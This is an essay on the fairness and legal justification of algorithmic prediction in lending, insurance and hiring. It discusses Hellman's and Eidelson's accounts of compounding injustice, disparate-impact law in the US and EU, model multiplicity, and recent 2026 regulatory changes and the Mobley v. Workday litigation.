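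A third complaint is that predictive models judge individuals by statistics about groups. Adding more inputs doesn't fully answer it. A lender that knows an applicant's income, job and payment record is still relying on how people with similar records behaved, only in a smaller group. Banning all such judgements would rule out prediction. Loi and colleagues note that complete information may be too expensive to collect or invade people's privacy, so it can be right to decide without it. The complaint is much stronger when a decision-maker ignores information that is cheap and harmless to collect, such as whether a loan applicant's work is seasonal.

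### Compounding past wrongs

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Deborah Hellman (2020) discusses predictive relationships that exist because someone was wronged. In her example, Amy's partner abuses her. Women in Amy's position are more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that sets prices by risk will charge her more. The insurer's data is accurate and the risk is relevant to life insurance, but the abuse now costs Amy money as well as causing her physical and emotional harm.

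According to Hellman, a decision-maker compounds an injustice if it takes the injustice, or its immediate effects, as its reason for acting and its action makes the resulting harm worse. An employer can therefore compound an injustice without knowing about it. For example, Aliyah lacks skills because the state unjustly underfunded her school, and an employer rejects her for lacking them. Hellman thinks the state is more to blame, but that the employer bears some responsibility for deepening the harm.

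This is a reason against the action, but other reasons can outweigh it. For example, a hospital shouldn't hire Aliyah as a surgeon if she can't operate. The idea goes back to a 1969 American case, which *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2017) starts from. The court prohibited a paper company's seniority system that kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs.

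It is unclear which inputs the argument applies to. Employers discriminate against Darnell because of his race, so he earns less. A lender that knows income disadvantages Black applicants uses credit history, health and marital status instead. Hellman thinks that using these inputs may compound the same injustice, since low pay can affect them too. But nearly everything about a person has some connection to past injustice, and Hellman admits that the definition is rough. The refused applicant's case is clearer. If the earlier refusals were discriminatory, her short history is their direct result, and a lender that counts it against her compounds the wrong.

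Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, shares the concern but thinks Hellman misidentifies what is wrong. Hellman objects to how a person is treated in light of that person's own past. Eidelson finds it more plausible to object that selecting people in ways that reinforce racial or gender inequality will have bad effects on society.

Inequality that follows group lines does damage that an equally large inequality without that pattern would not. Employers who notice that a group has fewer skills on average start to treat membership in it as a sign of low skill. Members of the group then have less reason to acquire skills, which seems to confirm the employers' view. If people mostly live among and know others of their own race, one person's bad luck also reduces opportunities for the people nearby. Eidelson's objection would apply even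 if employers could perfectly predict who would perform best and hired those people, so more accurate predictions would not resolve it.

The two arguments give different results for individuals. Suppose two applicants have equally poor skills, one because of an unjustly underfunded school and the other because of a childhood illness. Hellman's argument gives the employer a special reason to help the first. Under Eidelson's, it matters whether rejecting people like them deepens a pattern of inequality, and neither applicant's history matters in itself. The employer therefore doesn't have to investigate everyone's past. But Eidelson's argument doesn't easily account for a man whose partner abuses him. Charging him more for life insurance would hardly worsen a pattern of inequality against men, yet he seems to have the same complaint as Amy.

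### Higher car insurance prices in a poor district

The example of an imaginary insurer shows where these arguments lead to different verdicts. Each year, 5 in every 100 drivers have an accident in the richer of a city's two districts, and 8 in every 100 do in the poorer one. The average claim is 5,000, so the insurer expects to pay 250 per driver in the richer district and 400 in the poorer one, and it charges exactly these amounts. Worse roads account for 100 of the 150 difference, and longer commutes account for the other 50. A faithful explanation shows that living in the poorer district adds 150 to the price.

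The district is relevant to an insurer's price, because the price should reflect the claims the insurer expects to pay. Using the district would be open to objection on grounds of relevance if the insurer also used it to decide how quickly to pay people.

Someone who cares about choice will object to the 100 for the state of the roads, because residents didn't choose it and many can't afford to move. The 50 for distance driven is harder to judge, since people have some control over how far they drive, but often not much. A wealthy resident who could move but prefers to stay would have a weaker complaint about both.

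Someone who wants individual treatment will object that careful drivers in the poorer district pay for the others. Suppose that half the district's drivers are careful and have 5 accidents per 100 drivers a year, while the other half have 11. With tracking devices, the insurer could charge the careful half 250 and the other half 550. The careful drivers would no longer pay for the others, but the district's average price would still be 400, and the insurer would know where all these drivers had been.

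For Hellman, the verdict depends on why the roads are bad. For Eidelson, it depends on who lives beside them. Applied to four versions of the district, their arguments give these results:

| Why the roads are worse | Who lives in the poorer district | Does the price compound an injustice? | Does it reinforce patterned inequality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council unjustly neglected them | Mostly a disadvantaged racial group | Yes | Yes |
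| The council unjustly neglected them | The same racial mix as elsewhere | Yes | Not by race |
| The ground is steep and icy | Mostly a disadvantaged racial group | Not through the roads | Yes |
| The ground is steep and icy | The same racial mix as elsewhere | Not through the roads | Not by race |

The explanation of the insurer's model is the same in all four versions.

Lippert-Rasmussen's *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust* gives reasons to accept the higher price even in the first version. Indirect discrimination means disadvantaging a group through a rule that doesn't mention that group. He argues that a disadvantage in one benefit isn't unjust if the overall distribution of benefits and burdens is just. For example, if residents of the poorer district paid 150 less in local tax, they might have no complaint about the higher insurance price. He also argues that justice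 concerns individuals, not group averages. The district price also burdens rich residents of the poorer district, and it doesn't help poor drivers who live in the richer one.

An insurer that accepted Hellman's or Eidelson's objection couldn't easily act on it alone. If 80% of its customers live in the richer district, it would have to charge everyone 280. Drivers in the poorer district would save 120 and the others would pay 30 more. A competitor could then offer 250 in the richer district and take those customers, which would push the first insurer's price back towards 400. A regulator could require every insurer to charge the same price in both districts, or the council could repair the roads, which would also prevent accidents.

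The accounts of justification differ on who should hear this argument. Loi and colleagues would have the insurer publish its aim of matching prices to expected claims, and its predicted and actual claims in each district. Vredenburgh would also want drivers to know that a shorter commute lowers their risk, though they cannot get the road repaired. Pamuk writes about governments, so on that approach it would make most sense for the regulator to defend letting insurers price by district.

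### Six conditions

Together, these views suggest six conditions for using a true relationship fairly. Nobody discussed here proposes this exact list, and most of the conditions have opponents.

| Condition | What an explanation can contribute | Who would reject or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| The target measures what the decision is about | The name of the target, if the explanation covers the design | No one outright, but Pamuk would leave the choice of target open to political challenge |
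| Predictions are about equally accurate for each group | Hints about where to look for errors | Loi and colleagues would let designers defend another standard of fairness |
| Someone knows why the relationship holds | The relationship that needs a cause | Babic and colleagues accept reliable methods that nobody fully understands, and Eidelson's objection doesn't depend on history |
| The ground for the decision is permissible | Evidence of which inputs the model uses | Supporters of machine-written justifications look at the stated reasons instead |
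| No fairer alternative works about as well | Ideas for inputs to replace | Lippert-Rasmussen's argument makes it unnecessary if the overall distribution is just |
| People can contest the decision | A rule and its stated effect on the person | Babic and colleagues would not require a justification for every decision, and Loi and colleagues oppose arbitrary exceptions for individuals |

An explanation helps most with the fourth condition and the last. A faithful explanation can show that a model uses a protected attribute or a feature such as a red sports car, but not whether that use is wrong. Loi and colleagues note, for example, that designers may use race to make error rates more equal.

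Checking for comparable accuracy requires outcome records. In the insurance case, the insurer would compare predicted with actual claims in each district. Even if they matched, Eidelson would not be satisfied, because accurate predictions can still reproduce an unequal pattern.

The condition about alternatives requires someone to build and test them. The explanation shows that the insurer uses district, which suggests trying mileage instead. If mileage captured only the part of the gap due to commuting, the difference in average prices would fall from 150 to 50, but the insurer would predict claims less accurately. The condition doesn't specify how much accuracy the insurer should give up. Under Hellman's argument, it should give up more if the council neglected the roads than if the ground is icy.

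A driver who contests a price can use the explanation to get it corrected if the insurer has recorded the wrong address or mileage. But if the driver thinks the district price itself is unfair, there is no error to correct, and the driver needs someone with the power to change the rule. Kolářová and Schmude warn that individual complaints can't fix faults in a whole system, and want institutions to check their own systems rather than leave that to the people they judge.

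## What the law asks for beyond an explanation

A driver who objects to the district price itself needs a law that makes the insurer justify its rules. American and European lawmakers have created duties to justify rules, but have mostly kept them separate from the duty to explain a decision. An institution can fully comply with the duty to explain without having to justify its rules.

### Notices to rejected borrowers

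The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bars American lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the rules, known as Regulation B. A lender that turns someone down must give the specific principal reasons in an adverse-action notice, or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't simply write that the applicant's score was too low.

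The official commentary on the regulation requires little detail, and it treats listing more than four reasons as unlikely to help. A lender doesn't have to state how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The lender must disclose a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

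Lenders also have some choice in how they pick the reasons. They can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for credit history and 30 for income. The larger shortfall is in income if the lender uses people who only just passed, who average 30 and 45, but in credit history if it uses all applicants, who average 38 and 42. Both answers are lawful and correct. Shapley values can also differ with the comparison population.

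The applicant whom other lenders turned down for ten years would get a notice listing "length of credit history". She could use it to correct a wrong date in her file. But the lender doesn't have to tell her why short histories are correlated with default, or whether another rule would predict default equally well and harm fewer people like her.

### European rights to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The leading case began in Austria, where a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how the assessment worked.

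The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that the explanation of an automated credit decision must enable the customer to understand and challenge it, according to the court's press release on case C-203/22, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can tell which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't follow it. The court suggested telling customers how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims trade secrets must show them to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

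This goes further than the American notice because it ties the explanation to a right to contest the decision, but the customer still needs a ground for contesting it. The company may satisfy the right to information by telling the customer that two more years of credit history would have changed the result. Whether it may count a short credit history against people depends on other rules, such as discrimination law or the GDPR's separate requirement to process data fairly.

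Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends the right to an explanation to some decisions where a human makes the final choice. It covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Someone affected by a decision can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A bank might truthfully reply that the system rated the applicant as high-risk, mainly because of a short credit history, and that a loan officer followed the rating. The bank could give the same reply whether or not its rule was fair.

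People can be confident of this right only from December 2027. Under the original Act, Article 86 applied from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act. *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* reports that the amendment postponed the high-risk obligations for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a section on remedies, separate from those obligations, so a rejected applicant could argue that it already applies. A bank could reply that the right presupposes a high-risk system and that the rules on such systems are not yet in operation.

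### The American test for unjustified disparities

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the Supreme Court applied it to a company that required applicants to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The rules were easy to understand, but the court held them unlawful without finding that the company meant to discriminate. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact, and they call intentional discrimination disparate treatment.

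Congress wrote the test into Title VII in 1991. It has three steps, as the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) describes them:

1. The people suing show that a particular employment practice causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
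3. If the employer succeeds, the people suing can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparity.

Suppose an employer uses a model to choose whom to interview. A thousand people from each of two groups apply, and the model picks 500 from group 1 and 300 from group 2, so group 2's selection rate is 60% of group 1's. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

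An explanation can help at the first step by isolating the part of the model responsible for the disparity, such as an input for gaps in employment. If nobody can separate the parts, Title VII lets the court treat the whole process as one practice, so an employer can't avoid the test by using a model that nobody can interpret.

At the second step, the employer needs evidence about the job. The 1978 guidelines call for a validation study, which might show that people with higher scores later perform better. An explanation showing that the model uses years of experience makes a link to the job plausible, but someone still has to check that link against job performance.

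### Many models with the same accuracy

The third step requires a comparison with models the employer didn't choose. Suppose the employer's developers could have trained a second model, B, on the same data:

| | Model A (in use) | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Invited from group 1 | 500 | 450 |
| Invited from group 2 | 300 | 350 |
| Suitable people among the 800 invited | 600 | 600 |
| Group 2's rate as a share of group 1's | 60% | 78% |

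Both models invite the same 700 people, and each also invites 100 whom the other rejects. They make the same number of mistakes, but about different people.

This is common for several reasons. Accuracy is calculated across everyone, so many different sets of mistakes produce the same figure. Inputs overlap, so a model can rely on one and make little use of another that carries much the same information. Developers also make arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers from which training starts. Finally, they can measure accuracy only roughly. On 1,000 test cases, a measured accuracy of 90% is uncertain by about 2 percentage points either way, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

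Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, argue that this lets developers choose a fairer model without giving up accuracy. It also weakens a common defence, because a company can't say it needed model A for accuracy if B is just as accurate. By their reasoning, the 100 people whom only B would have invited can also reasonably ask why the employer used the model that rejected them, and the employer can't answer that it was more accurate.

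A complete explanation of model A would not reveal that model B exists. To find B, someone has to train and compare many models, and usually only the developer has the data to do so. This is a problem for the legal test, under which the people suing must produce the alternative. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Black, Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that companies should have a duty to make a reasonable search for alternatives before they use a model. Selbst and Barocas want developers to keep records of the versions they tried, which would show whether they had made such a search.

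Such a search can find a model that looks fairer and equally accurate on the data used to find it but does worse on new people, as Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) point out in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*. They conclude that no purely numerical definition of an alternative will work and that courts will need a standard of reasonableness. The search also covers only what the developer measures. If performance reviews in the training data underrate group 2, a model that matches A's accuracy predicts those reviews as well as A does, but this doesn't show how well it predicts the quality of people's work.

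### The European test

European equality law has a similar test for what it calls indirect discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, for example, an apparently neutral practice may not put people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

In 2015, the Court of Justice ruled on a case about CHEZ, a Bulgarian electricity company that put meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. Residents could see what the company had done, and the company explained that it wanted to prevent tampering. The court accepted this aim as legitimate but told the Bulgarian judges to check whether less harmful methods would work. Even if none would, the judges had to consider whether the benefit was outweighed by the harm to residents, who couldn't easily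 read their own meters and whose whole district was stigmatised by the practice.

The three American steps don't include that last comparison. An American employer can win if no equally effective alternative exists, while a European court could still find that the practice does too much harm for what it achieves.

A missing explanation can also shift the burden of proof. In a 1989 case about the Danish company Danfoss, the Court of Justice held that if a pay system is completely opaque and women earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system doesn't discriminate. Publishing the pay rules would remove the opacity, but the employer might still have to justify the rules.

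### The change to American credit rules

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. By spring 2026, the CFPB had told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact when supervising lenders and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

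The CFPB amended Regulation B on 22 April 2026, effective 21 July. Since 1977, the regulation had stated that Congress intended an "effects test", modelled on *Griggs*, to apply to credit. The new text states that ECOA does not provide for one. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the consumer advocacy group NCLC, notes that the change left the rules on adverse-action notices untouched.

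The effect is clearest for the lender that approves everyone from area H and nobody from area L, and so approves 80% of group 1 and 30% of group 2. Under the old wording, an investigator could start from this gap. The lender's rule then had to meet a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't meet as well with less disparity. Under the new wording, a neutral input is a problem only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage people by a protected attribute. A lender whose model learned the pattern by itself has no such intention, so the federal agency no longer requires it to justify the gap. The lender must still tell every rejected applicant that the reason was where they live.

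The CFPB's main argument, about the statute's wording, has some merit. When the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims about housing in 2015, it relied partly on phrases about the consequences of actions, and ECOA has no equally clear phrase. NCLC replies that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it extended the act in the 1970s, that *Griggs* itself interpreted language similar to ECOA's, and that regulators of both parties read the act as allowing disparate-impact claims for 50 years. Courts will have to decide, and they don't have to defer to the agency. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued over the rule in Washington, D.C., and two more organisations sued in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

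Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and many states have their own laws. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), which is favorable to the rule, predicts that it will affect credit cards, car finance and personal loans most.

### The dispute over employment

On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the US government, concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had been applying the doctrine of disparate impact unconstitutionally. The office argues that the doctrine pushes employers to make decisions based on race to avoid lawsuits. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the city of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court held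 that throwing out the results was unlawful discrimination.

They would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect hidden intentional discrimination, and they would change every step of the test:

| Step | 1978 guidelines | Office of Legal Counsel |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | A gap in the overall selection process leads the employer to look for the cause | The people suing must identify the practice and prove that it caused the gap |
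| Job-relatedness | The employer needs a validation study, with between 19 and 34 essential items of documentation | Any rational link is enough, and the employer's tests and background checks count as job-related unless shown otherwise |
| Alternative | The employer looks for alternatives as part of validation | The people suing must prove that an alternative works just as well, including on cost |

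For a screening model, the lower standard at the second step matters most. People can find a plausible link between almost any input and good work, as the executive did with web browsers. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach on this ground in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows wants employers to show that a screening device measures what the job requires. The Office's lawyers answer that ordinary employers can't understand the guidelines, let alone follow them, and that the cost discourages new methods. These are good reasons to simplify validation but weaker reasons to accept a plausible explanation instead, especially from a company that already has the data to test its model.

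The lawyers' position on the third step is hard to apply. They count even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, so an employer that switched from model A to model B because B invites more people from group 2 might be discriminating. But they also treat refusing an equally good alternative as evidence of discrimination. The Supreme Court offered a way to resolve this conflict in *Ricci*, where it accepted that employers may consider, before anyone takes a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. Choosing model B before any applications arrive seems more like designing a fair test than discarding results that people have already earned.

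The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind courts. It doesn't change Title VII or stop individuals from suing (Zheliabovskii, 2026, *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*). The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the 1978 guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about race in middle school admissions (ABC News, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). Law360 expects the case to address disparate-impact evidence and says it could affect employers (*Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*).

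### Mobley v. Workday

Rejected job applicants are in nearly the opposite position to rejected borrowers. They can still sue over disparate impact, but federal law usually gives them no right to know why an employer turned them down. The best-known lawsuit about hiring software shows how hard it is to sue without knowing the reason.

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. According to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026), Mobley alleged that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled.

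The court has ruled on whether the case can proceed and who can join it, but not yet on whether Workday's software discriminates. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed disparate-impact claims, on the theory that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 she preliminarily certified a group claim of age discrimination, so other applicants could be notified and join. In June 2026 Sellers reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that a judge had again refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company.

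More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs want to add nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to refuse those classes and break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes its arguments, on which the court has not yet ruled:

- Employers, not Workday, decide whom to reject, and each employer chooses which features to switch on.
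- For most of the people who joined, nothing shows that the disputed features ever scored or ranked them.
- The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data from Workday contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.
- Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and nearly 500 that didn't.

The last argument is weaker than it sounds. Suppose employers without the feature interview 5% of older applicants and those with it interview 3%. Older applicants would have lost two in every five interviews because of the feature. But at least 95% of them would report rejection or silence in both cases, so only comparing the interview rates could show the difference.

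The other arguments mostly concern the first step of the test, whether a particular practice caused a disparity. One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, compares a résumé with a job posting. A faithful explanation of this feature might show which skills raise a score. The plaintiffs would also need records of which employers had switched it on, how old the applicants were, what scores they received and what recruiters did with the scores.

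The Justice Department's lawyers left age claims out of their June opinion, so the largest part of the case so far doesn't depend on that dispute. Judge Lin will hear arguments about the proposed classes and the age group on 9 March 2027.
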